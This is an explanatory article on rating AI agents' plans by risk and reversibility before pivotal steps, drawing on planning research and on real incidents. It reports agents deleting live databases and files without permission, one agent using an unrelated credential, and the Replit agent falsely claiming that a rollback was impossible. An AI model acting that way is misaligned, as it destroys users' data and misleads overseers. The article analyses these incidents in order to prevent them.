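# Comparing an AI agent's plans on risk and reversibility before an irreversible step

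## Irreversible steps in the work of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work step by step towards a goal that a person gave it. A chatbot only answers, but an agent, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains, can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services, so a wrong guess can become a wrong action. Companies now let agents deploy programs, manage cloud servers and run statements against live databases. Most steps in such work are easy to correct, but a few are not, such as deleting a database or switching a running business from one database to another. Before a step of that kind, the agent or the people responsible for it can draw up several plans and compare how risky each one is and how far it can be reversed.

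### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the goal and everything that has happened so far, then writes out its reasoning about what to do next (think). It then writes a tool call, which is a request for one action through software, and the surrounding program carries out that action (act). The program adds the result, such as an error message or a list of rows, to the text the model reads (observe), and the loop repeats.

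Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) built a simple agent with three tools for their experiments in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. One tool runs a database statement, one lists what the database contains, and one files a final report. The agent gets at most fifteen turns to finish a task.

At each turn the model normally writes one action and the program runs it. The model may mention alternatives in its reasoning, but the basic loop neither requires a second candidate nor compares candidates. So the agent tends to carry out the first action that looks plausible given what it has read. This is sensible for most work. If an edit breaks a test, the agent sees the failure in the next observation and edits again, and comparing five versions of every edit beforehand would take more work than repairing the occasional bad one. But the agent sees the error only after it has acted,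 which is too late to help much if the action has destroyed something.

### What makes a step pivotal

A pivotal step is one that largely determines the outcome of the task and is hard or impossible to reverse. Either property can occur without the other. Selling a house has both, because much depends on the sale and the buyer need not sell the house back. Setting an alarm for an early flight has high stakes, since the trip may depend on it, but the traveler can easily change the time before falling asleep. Cracking an egg is impossible to reverse but hardly matters if there are more eggs. Moving a chair across the room matters little and is easy to reverse.

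A long comparison of plans is worthwhile only before a step that is both irreversible and high-stakes, such as selling a house. A rule that stopped the agent at every irreversible action would also stop it for trivial ones, such as overwriting temporary files and sending routine messages, which agents do all day. A rule based on stakes alone would hold up actions that anyone could undo a minute later.

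The risk and reversibility of a command depend on what it acts on and the system around it. The same line of code can delete a table of test data or a table of customers. Reversibility also comes in degrees. Until April 2026, customers of the cloud host Railway had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume if they made it through the website, but a deletion sent through Railway's programming interface took effect at once. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes this discrepancy in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* because a customer had just run into it.

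### The database cutover

A cutover is the moment when live reads and writes move from an old system to a new one. An online shop that has outgrown its database, for example, has to move every order, payment and address to the new system. Customers keep adding records during the copying, so a single copy is out of date before it is complete.

Engineers usually start with a bulk copy, loading a snapshot of the old database into the new one, which may take hours. A replication program then copies each later change from the old database to the new one, until the new one trails by seconds or less. Throughout this process, customers' orders go to the old database first, so the engineers can discard the new one and start again, losing only time.

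The engineers then make the switch. The shop briefly stops accepting writes while the last changes reach the new database. The engineers check that the two systems match, point the shop's programs at the new database, and let writes resume.

In the first second after a shop's programs switch to a new database, a rollback (a return to the old one) is still simple, because engineers only have to point the programs back. Once a customer places an order, that order exists only in the new database, and a rollback would lose it unless someone copies it across. If the shop takes 20 orders a minute, the new database alone holds 200 orders after ten minutes and 14,400 after twelve hours, along with the related payments and address changes. By then the old database's stock figures are wrong, and the new one may store some data in a form the old one can't hold. Engineers can keep a rollback practical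 by replicating changes from the new database to the old, but they have to set this up before they need it. Without it, a fault noticed the next morning needs a very different repair from the same fault noticed after five minutes.

Comparing plans before a cutover is easier because everyone knows it is coming. The best-known accidents with AI agents, however, happened at steps nobody had marked as important.

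### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the agent of Replit, a platform where users make software by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze on changes without his permission. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It still ran a command that deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

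It is less certain why the agent did this. According to the explanation it generated afterwards, reproduced in PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* (2025), the trigger was a set of database queries that came back empty. A model's later account of itself is weak evidence of what produced the command. If the explanation is right, the agent treated an empty result as a fault to repair, without checking what the result meant or whose data the repair would affect. The second check was important because development work and live data shared a single database, which SaaStr had not realised either.

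The agent's output then included another unchecked claim, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one and wrote in a post that "the rollback did work" (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which is probably a loose description of the same event. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from live ones and promising a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

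The DataTalks.Club case began on 26 February 2026, when Alexey Grigorev, the engineer behind that course platform, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He managed both sites with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps an inventory of it in a state file. The agent had recommended keeping the two projects apart, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The state file was on his old computer, and without it Terraform treated the account as empty and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped the run and asked the agent to delete only the new duplicates.

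*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, from Grigorev's newsletter alexeyondata, describes what happened next. While the agent was deleting duplicates through Amazon's command-line tool, Grigorev copied over his old Terraform folder for it to use for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file, which listed the whole course platform, replaced the current one. The agent then switched methods, writing that because Terraform had created the duplicates, removing them with "terraform destroy" would be "cleaner and simpler". That command removes everything listed in the state file. The agent did not check that the file listed only duplicates, and Grigorev thought the reasoning looked logical and let it run the command.

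The agent deleted the servers, the network, the automated snapshots and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. Amazon's support staff found one snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it about a day later. One recovered table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a set-up mistake on a new laptop, but that explains only part of it. The missing state file led to the duplicates, and the deletion hit the live platform because the real state file had since been added.

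PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science, its coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) encountered a credential mismatch during a routine job in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a Railway storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. The deletion call took nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that his team had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete volumes. The agent later explained that it had assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging.

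Accounts of the recovery conflict mostly because they were written at different times. Crane wrote his about thirty hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* (2026) and Techzine describe that stage, when the data was only partly restored and still had gaps. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Railway and Crane agree that the data was recovered, so reports of a permanent gap are out of date, but the evidence that all of it was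 recovered is mainly Railway's word.

The source of the recovered copy is a little less clear. Abdelwahab describes off-site disaster backups that Railway keeps even for customers who have not configured any, but does not say the copy came from them. Kaya and colleagues state that the data came from Railway's own backups. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface.

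### How far the cases carry

In all three accounts, the agent ran the destructive command without first weighing a safer way to do the job. The DataTalks.Club agent did compare two ways of deleting, but it compared them on tidiness. The method it abandoned, deleting named resources one at a time, was probably better on reversibility because it gives someone a chance to notice when the wrong one is deleted.

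Kaya and colleagues, who have some stake in the matter because they develop a database tool, also conclude that the instructions stopped none of these agents and that a layer the agent could not reach saved the data each time. The second conclusion fits Amazon's hidden snapshot and Railway's recovery very well. It seems slightly overstated for Replit, where the rollback was an ordinary platform feature that worked because the agent's command had not affected the earlier versions.

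There may be no backup from which to restore what an agent deletes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a case where there was one. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of notes and his syllabus for autumn 2026. He recovered the files through Dropbox, the file-storage service. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that was clearing out a test copy of a project, followed links from the copy into the live files and deleted about 48,000 of them, along with the stored history from which the developer might have rebuilt them. TechRadar mentions no recovery, but the story rests on a Reddit post that is no longer online. The cause of a Swedish case from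 October 2026 is disputed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet blame an agent for deleting a finished season of a television show whose backup had failed, while the broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor".

We can't estimate from stories like these how often agents do this, because people rarely write about cleanups that go well, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about some that go badly. Controlled trials are a better basis for an estimate. Kaya and colleagues ran thousands of them, though with small models and an invented shop.

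It is also unclear whether comparing plans would have saved any of these databases. Each agent seems to have acted on a false belief about the system. One believed that it was allowed to delete the data, another that the inventory listed only duplicates, and the third that the volume belonged to staging. An agent that scores five plans using the same false belief will rate the deletion as safe in every comparison. But almost any list of options at PocketOS would have included asking Crane about the credential, and an agent doesn't need to understand Railway's volumes to see that asking is easier to reverse than deleting. So a comparison might help by adding a safe option or by forcing someone to check the facts behind a rating. It would do neither unless something first flagged the step as pivotal, and all three agents' tasks were only to fix or tidy something.

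At a pivotal step, the agent or the people overseeing it generate several substantially different plans, including waiting and asking. They rate each plan on its risk and on how far they could undo it, and test the leading ones somewhere harmless, such as on a copy of the database. Then they choose one and decide in advance what would make them abandon it. Before doing most of this work, they also have to decide quickly whether the step warrants it, because comparisons take time and computing power and sometimes block an action that would have been fine.

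## Generating alternative plans

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws a token other than the most likely one. The simplest way to get five plans is to send the same request five times at a temperature above zero. This is called independent sampling because the model writes each answer without the others in its input. Drawing a different token early on can lead to a different plan, or only to different wording.

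The program can also request all five plans in one answer, so that the model writes each plan with the earlier ones in its context. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) compared the two methods on a simple path-generation task. Separate draws levelled off at 11 distinct paths, while lists of five or ten included paths that the separate draws had missed.

### Tree of Thoughts

Both methods produce whole plans, while Tree of Thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed in 2023, branches partway through. The model proposes several ways to continue an unfinished plan and scores each one in a separate request. The program keeps the best few and repeats the process. In a database cutover, an unfinished plan that ends with "start replication" might continue with a pause in writes at 3 a.m., a trial with staff accounts, or a replication link back to the old system. *Multi-Path Plan Generator*, a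 design guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives Tree of Thoughts as its example of offering choices at each step. It notes that users can then confirm every step, though this requires more communication between user and agent.

The method depends heavily on the scores. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), concludes that search works best where something can reliably verify the final result, as unit tests do for code. A live cutover has no comparable check until after the switch. The model's own rating of a half-finished plan is less reliable, and searching harder with poor ratings may just find plans that the model rates highly without being better.

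*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluates a method in which the model proposes three continuations for each unfinished plan, scores them from 0 to 10 and keeps the best two, over six rounds. Compared with asking for a plan directly, this lowered the success rate of three of the four models and used about 22 times as many tokens. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 57.5% to 42.5%. With only 40 tasks, the differences were too small to be statistically reliable, but they give no reason to expect a gain.

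### Plan graphs and TAPE

*TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) merges plans into a graph, so the good opening of one plan can be joined to the good ending of another, which a tree doesn't allow. The model first writes several complete plans in one answer, four in the main experiments, and predicts the state of the world after each action. Where two plans pass through the same predicted state, the model merges them.

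The model then scores the states and estimates how much of the budget of moves, time or money each action will use. One of the tests was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. A solved position scores 1, a position from which the player can no longer win scores −1, and any other position scores 0, so the method penalises irreversible mistakes directly. A solver, an ordinary optimisation program rather than a language model, then picks the path with the highest total score that fits the remaining budget.

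During execution, the program restricts the model's output to the next action on the chosen path. This addresses what Jeong and colleagues call sampling error, where the model reasons its way to one action but requests a different one in its tool call. In one Sokoban run, the model reasoned that it should push the box right, then moved up. After each action, the program compares the real state with the predicted one and builds a new graph if they differ.

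Jeong and colleagues altered four benchmarks so that mistakes were hard to recover from. On the harder versions, TAPE raised success rates by an average of 21 percentage points. On easy Sokoban puzzles, with two moves to spare and the model gpt-4.1-mini, the ordinary agent loop solved 4%, an agent that wrote one full plan first solved 20%, and TAPE solved 46%. Most of this gain did not come from having more plans, since the two simpler agents reached only 8% and 22% when they also drew four plans at each step and took the best.

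Removing the restriction on output cut TAPE's success rate to 36%, and removing replanning cut it to 38%. Letting the model choose the path instead of the solver cut it only to 42%, a drop within the margin of error, so the solver's contribution is the least certain part of the result. TAPE also did worse with eight plans than with four, possibly because the model made more mistakes assembling the larger graph.

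TAPE reduced planning errors less than its theory predicts. Suppose each proposed action has a probability ε of making the goal unreachable. If d different actions fail independently, all of them fail with probability ε to the power d. In Sokoban, 50.7% of the actions planned in the ordinary loop made the goal unreachable. Two independent candidates should lower that rate to about 26%, and four to about 7%, provided the solver always picks a good action when there is one. TAPE's measured rate was 36.7%. Mistakes in the graph probably explain some of the gap, as do plans that propose the same action. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since the same model wrote every candidate from the same information.

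### One plan in five wordings

Five plans for deleting a storage volume can differ in commands, order and tone but all depend on the same false belief about what the volume contains.

If n judgements have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies this statistical formula to AI models that vote on an answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured ρ for small models that were estimating quantities. Two answers from the same model had errors correlated at 0.906, so 30 answers carry as much information as about 1.1 independent ones. For five answers, the formula gives about 1.08. Between different models the correlation was 0.591, so answers from five models would carry as much information as about 1.5 independent ones.

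The formula suits averaging numerical estimates better than choosing a plan, which requires only one good plan in the set and a way to recognise it. Still, agents show the same clustering. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) ran several copies of a search agent on one question and found that they opened with nearly identical queries, retrieved overlapping evidence and failed together. Choosing a varied set of opening queries raised the chance that at least one copy succeeded by five to seven percentage points on questions that needed several facts, with no extra computing. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), coding agents made five separate attempts at each software fault and edited many of the same files even when every attempt failed.

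The clearest comparison between different plans and variations on one plan comes from robotics. *PlanDiv* (2026) repeatedly returned a robot to the same starting state and carried out every candidate, so that each had a real outcome. The first candidate succeeded from 76.2% of the starting states. With eight variations on one plan, at least one succeeded from 86.1% of the states. With eight candidates that followed different plans, the figure was 92.1%. Four different plans reached 88.8%, which was still higher than eight variations on one plan.

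Variety doesn't always help. *HeavySkill* (2026) generated 256 attempts at each of a set of competition mathematics problems and found that picking the most varied ones worked about as well as picking at random. Perhaps the 256 attempts already contained most of the variety the model could produce. How one measures variety may also matter. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) counts two solutions as the same strategy if they share a mathematical plan, however differently they are worded, and two human annotators applying that definition mostly agreed. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) likewise groups solutions by approach and counts the groups. By this standard, the number of plans an agent writes is a poor measure of their variety. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), agents that could write up to four plans per task wrote 3.35 on average, but that figure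 doesn't show how many of the plans used different strategies.

One remedy is to use several models, as *SYMPHONY* (2026) does when it assigns different models to propose the branches of a search, but models also share misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. So an overseer shouldn't treat agreement between plans as evidence of safety. If four out of five plans delete the volume, all four may rest on the same unchecked belief.

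### Asking for different kinds of plan

Another approach is to define in advance what makes two plans different. *ExComm* (2026) has a separate module compare the plans of agents working in parallel and redirect those that overlap. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) lets the user define a meaningful difference in formal logic, because planners otherwise tend to return plans that differ in form but do the same thing. Before a pivotal step, the most important differences are which beliefs a plan depends on and how late someone can call it off.

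An agent can build these differences in by writing one plan of each of five kinds:

- Do nothing yet.
- Gather a missing fact.
- Act on a small part first.
- Add a way back, then act.
- Act at once.

Acting at once succeeds only if everything the agent believes about the system is true. Waiting depends on few beliefs, mainly that delay will do little harm. At PocketOS, the car-rental software company whose agent deleted its live database, waiting would have meant leaving the credential mismatch alone and reporting it. Gathering a fact would have meant finding out which systems used the volume, and adding a way back would have meant first making a backup outside the volume. The agent probably couldn't have usefully tried a small part of the deletion first, because the call removed a whole volume. An agent can leave out a kind of plan for a reason like that, but it should state the reason,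 because the omitted plan may be the safe one.

None of these experiments tested this list. The robot results suggest that differences in plan matter more than differences in detail, but they don't show that these five differences are the right ones for a database.

### The kinds applied to a cutover

The standard methods for moving a live database correspond fairly closely to the five kinds. Doing nothing means the online shop stays on its old database while replication keeps the new one up to date. The engineers can wait for as long as the old system keeps working, so waiting has a point of no return only if there is a deadline, such as a disk that will fill up or a contract that will end.

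The engineers can rehearse the whole procedure on a copy of the shop to find out how long it takes and which records don't match. The rehearsal involves no irreversible step as long as the copy is isolated. If the copy can still charge customers' cards or send them emails, each charge or email is a small irreversible step.

The one-time switch is the simplest form of the procedure, in which every program moves to the new database at once. The engineers can freely abandon the switch until writes resume, and the first new order is the point of no return. Letting customers browse on the new database before they can buy anything delays that point slightly and might reveal a fault before then.

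Before they switch, the engineers add a way back by setting up reverse replication, which copies changes from the new database to the old. To roll back, they pause writes, let the old database catch up and point the programs back to it. This moves the point of no return from the switch to when the reverse copying stops. The engineers may turn it off after a week without problems, or it may stop working earlier because the shop starts to store something the old database can't hold. Reverse replication also copies mistakes, so if a fault in the new system records the wrong prices, the old database soon has them too.

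In a phased move, the engineers first send a small group of customers, perhaps 1% of them, to the new database and leave the others where they are. Each group reaches its own point of no return when its first new order arrives, so a fault in the first phase strands only that group's orders. Data that customers share makes a phased move harder. For example, if both databases keep a count of the same stock, the shop can sell the last pair of shoes twice. The method works best where each customer's records are separate, and it needs a reliable way to send each request to the right database.

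The shop can also have its programs save each order to both databases and keep reading from the old one while the engineers compare the two. When the records match, the programs start reading from the new database. Until the shop stops writing to the old database, it can go back by having the programs read from that one again. After that, the switch is irreversible. However, one of the two writes can fail while the other succeeds, or two updates can reach the databases in different orders. The records then no longer match, and unless someone keeps comparing them, the old database may become unsafe to return to.

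Engineers often combine these methods, for instance by rehearsing first, then moving customers in groups while reverse replication runs. If an agent lists only variations on the one-time switch, such as doing it at 2 a.m., at 4 a.m. or with a longer pause, it has effectively proposed one plan.

### TSB's migration in 2018

TSB, a British bank, had to choose between moving to a new platform all at once and moving in phases. It ran on systems that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, the two planned to move TSB to a platform that Sabadell's technology company would build and run. TSB moved a few services early, but it scheduled most of its roughly five million customers to move over one weekend in April 2018.

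The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the bank's two regulators, found that the data moved successfully. But the platform began to fail as soon as it opened, disrupting branches, telephone banking, the website and the mobile app. TSB did not return to normal until that December, and the two regulators fined it £48.65 million in December 2022. By the time it was clear how serious the problems were, customers were making payments on the new platform, and returning to Lloyds' systems would have meant transferring those payments back. TSB repaired the new platform instead.

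In 2019, the law firm Slaughter and May, which had reviewed the migration for TSB's board, criticised how the bank had weighed the risks of moving nearly everyone at once. It also found that performance tests had covered only one of the platform's two data centres. In a phased move, the first small group of customers might have noticed nothing, because they would have put little load on the system. As the groups grew, though, the strain would probably have appeared while most customers were still on the old systems.

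A phased move also had drawbacks. TSB would have had to run two sets of banking systems side by side, pass payments between them and pay Lloyds for longer. The bank might not have chosen the phased move even after a fair comparison, but the single switch left it very exposed to a fault that testing had missed.

### Whether the plans would work

Five different kinds of plan are no use if none can be carried out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether models' plans would work on 50 planning tasks. The models read each task in ordinary English, and the researchers used a hidden formal description to check whether each action was allowed when it came and whether the plan reached the goal. Some tasks were close to an agent's real work, such as reassigning traffic so that a server could be shut down. Ten of the 50 had no solution.

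The best combination, GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step, wrote valid plans for 77.5% of the solvable tasks. Most failed plans contained an action that wasn't possible yet, like pointing the shop at a new database before the last orders have arrived. A person skimming five such plans could easily miss the misplaced step because the plans can read very well. If someone can write the rules down, a program that checks each action against them will find it.

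The results on unsolvable tasks are more worrying. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let the models answer that no plan existed, but the models did so in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. A model asked for five safe ways to delete a volume will therefore tend to supply five, even if no safe way exists. This is another reason to put waiting on the list from the start rather than rely on the model to suggest it.

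These figures aren't a reliable guide to the error rates of current agents. The four models, two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, were old by the time the study appeared in October 2026, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. Newer models very likely write more valid plans. It is less clear whether they are much better at recognising that no plan exists, so a developer would have to test that separately.

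### How far ahead to plan

A plan can also fail because it extends past what the agent knows. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies in text games with hidden information, such as finding a coin in a building with an unknown floor plan. A conservative agent plans only as far as it has observed, then looks again. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal and replans when the game rejects an action.

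Both policies solved similar shares of the tasks. In the coin game, the aggressive agents had far more actions rejected, and without hints about the floor plan they saved few calls to the model. When Huang and colleagues supplied accurate statistics, such as that one room lay west of another 83% of the time, the aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones. But the models treated these probabilities almost as facts. Those that wrote a formal description of the building for a solver often entered a likely connection as a certain one, so the solver could not account for the uncertainty.

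Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning where failures are serious or irreversible. The advice seems sensible, but their games tested it only on reversible failures, because a rejected action left the game unchanged and the agent could try again.

The study of valid plans appears to show the opposite. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let models act one step at a time, with an impossible action ending the attempt, the best success rate fell from 77.5% to 40%. The agents could check the current state before acting, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents were committing to single actions without a complete plan. Short commitments are safer only if the agent checks the state between actions.

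The two results are compatible if the agent separates writing a plan from committing to it. The agent should write out the shop's entire cutover, because only the full sequence shows that reverse replication has to be running before the switch. It should then commit only as far as the first unchecked fact, such as whether the old database can store an order created in the new one. If the old database can't, the planned rollback won't work, and the engineers need to know that while customers are still using the old database.

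## Rating how far a plan can be undone

When an agent has several plans for a pivotal step, the agent or its overseers need to know how much of each plan they could undo. The simplest definition of reversibility comes from research on automated planning, where a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "the shop is accepting orders" or "the programs use the old database". An action can run only when certain facts are true, and it adds some facts to the state and removes others. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the previous state.

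Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, use a stricter version. They call an action uniformly reversible over a set of states if the same sequence of actions undoes it, restoring the exact starting state, from every state in the set where the action is possible. Whether an action qualifies therefore depends on which states the set includes. Deleting a storage volume is uniformly reversible over states in which a particular backup holds a complete copy, because restoring that copy undoes the deletion, but not over all possible states, because in some of them no copy exists.

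The definition assumes that nobody else changes anything between the action and the undo. In a shop that takes 20 orders a minute, that assumption fails within seconds. The definition also requires a complete description of the system, and even with one, the search for an undo sequence can be slow. Deciding whether the same sequence, of reasonable length, can undo an action from every state is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

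Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, have tried to estimate reversibility from experience instead. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to attempt a task and another to return to the starting state. The program also learned to predict how well the return would go from each state, and abandoned an attempt when it was about to enter a state it probably couldn't return from.

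Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) estimated reversibility from the order of events. Their method, as *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it, trains a classifier to predict whether a move from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. A glass often goes from whole to broken but never back, so the classifier should learn that breaking is hard to undo. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this method for looking only within a fixed time window, which misses longer routes back, and for applying one threshold to every situation. It proposes an estimate that is continually updated from experience, combined with an explicit rollback.

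Learning of this kind takes many trials, some of which have to go wrong. An agent can fail repeatedly in a simulator, but it can't keep deleting a live database to learn that the deletion is permanent. Two recent rating schemes for agents, Reversibility Classes and POLAR, rely instead on written descriptions of what each tool does.

### Why a yes-or-no label fails

If an online shop charges a customer's card twice, it can refund the second charge, but it may lose a processing fee, and the customer may have gone without the money for a week. The refund is a compensating action, which offsets the effect without restoring the earlier state. An agent that can only label actions "reversible" or "irreversible" has to group the double charge with either a file edit it can undo in a second or the deletion of the only copy of a database.

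A yes-or-no label also leaves out who can carry out the undo, how long they have to do it, and how much time, work or money it will take. An agent may be able to reverse a change to a website by itself, while only the hosting company can restore a deleted volume. These differences matter when comparing plans, because one "reversible" plan might take five seconds to undo and another five days.

### Five classes of reversibility

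Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five Reversibility Classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent:

- **R0, no effect.** The call changes nothing outside the agent, so the agent may go ahead.
- **R1, restorable.** The agent can restore the earlier state exactly. It may act first and notify someone afterwards.
- **R2, compensable.** A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost. The agent asks first or spends from a budget that someone has approved.
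- **R3, hard to recover.** Recovery needs a person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort. The agent asks every time.
- **R4, irreversible.** Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect. The agent never does this on its own, though a person can authorise it.

A rating of R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log that lists every deleted row might meet the first condition but neither of the others.

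Under the third condition, Waghmare and Sufi rate any message deliberately sent to an outsider as R4, even if the agent can delete it later, because the recipient may have read it. But if a change triggers a notification as a side effect, they rate only the change. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

A call with several effects gets the class of its most serious effect. A tool that nobody has classified counts as R4. The details of a call can lower its class only if they match a narrow description of a safe use. For example, a database statement that starts with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, isn't automatically R0, because it can call a function that changes something.

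The people running the agent can also lower a call's class to R1 by first saving the state that the call would change. The software has to confirm that the copy exists before the call goes ahead; otherwise, the call keeps its original class. A saved copy of one file can't lower the class of a payment or of a change to a different file.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. They put 333 of the tools (62.1%) in R0, the label for tools that have no effect, and more than half of the other 203 (115) in R4, the most cautious label.

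Under the same standard, developers can attach hints to their own tools, such as that a tool only reads data or might destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and the result differed from their own label for 118 of them (24.5%). The 13 tools they had rated R2 were bound to differ, because no combination of hints means "compensable". More worryingly, ten tools they had rated R4 had hints describing them as read-only. However, neither set of labels is a verified standard, so the disagreements don't show which one is wrong.

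Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and classified 148 of them. Only 75 of the 148 ratings (50.7%) matched the draft labels, while 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious. The review can't show how accurate the labels are because it wasn't independent. Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 sampled labels at R0 and 30 of the 34 at R4, but with only one of the 31 at R1. Sufi put the other 30 R1 tools in more cautious classes, often because of different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. R1 is the first class in which a call changes something, and the suggested rule lets the agent make that change without asking. So it seems sensible for someone to verify each R1 label for the system in question.

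Waghmare and Sufi tested how a gate based on the classes might behave by applying it to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted how often the gate would have required approval and compared that with the count for a simple rule requiring approval before every write. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, so the classes didn't reduce interruptions.

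In other runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read. Waghmare and Sufi could link the attacker's success to a particular action in 29 of these runs. The gate would have stopped all 29 actions for approval, while the simple rule of asking before every write would have stopped 18. The gate caught the other 11 only because it treated web pages as a possible route for leaking data. Without that treatment it also caught 18, so in this replay asking before every write would have done about as well as the classes themselves. The attacks were deliberate, so the replay isn't good evidence about accidental deletions.

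### When an undo erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi also ran small recovery tests. In one set, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work every time. A second program, which restored the copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit, left the file alone and referred the problem to a person. A third program compared the saved copy with the later versions. It removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and it stopped when they were on the same line.

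The database tests had a similar result. An agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the standard undo, deleting the table, also removed that user's row. This returned the database to its original state, so the undo would have seemed perfect if judged only by comparing the two states. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend checking separately that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work is still there.

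The standard undo can even remove the wrong change. In Git, a program that records successive versions of files, the researchers undid the most recent saved version, but a colleague had added one since the agent's mistake. The undo removed the colleague's version from the project's main line and left the mistake in place.

An undo is safer when it reverses only what the agent changed. In another test, the researchers saved the old value of a database row before an agent changed it, and later restored that value only if the row still contained the agent's value. This worked even when someone had since edited a different row. When someone had edited the same row, the undo did nothing, and a person would have had to decide which value was right.

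Each test used only two or four small, specially made examples, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often they do. The shop would be very vulnerable to them. If the engineers undo the cutover after ten minutes by restoring a snapshot taken at the switch, they erase the 200 orders placed since. Reverse replication avoids this loss.

### Scoring a plan by its weakest step

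Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn reversibility into a number between 0 and 1. First, a person writes undo rules for every tool that can change something. Each rule includes a weight, w, for the author's confidence in it, and the type of rule determines the score:

- If another tool exactly reverses the action, the score is w.
- If the action can be reversed only under a stated condition, the score is w when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't.
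- If another tool can compensate for the action, the score is w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for what the compensation can't return, such as a cancellation fee.
- If the action uses up something irreplaceable, the score is 0.
- If the action has an effect outside the system, such as sending an email, the score is 0.

Before the agent makes a change, POLAR works backwards through the proposed actions and looks for a way to undo each one. The score of the whole sequence is the lowest score of any step:

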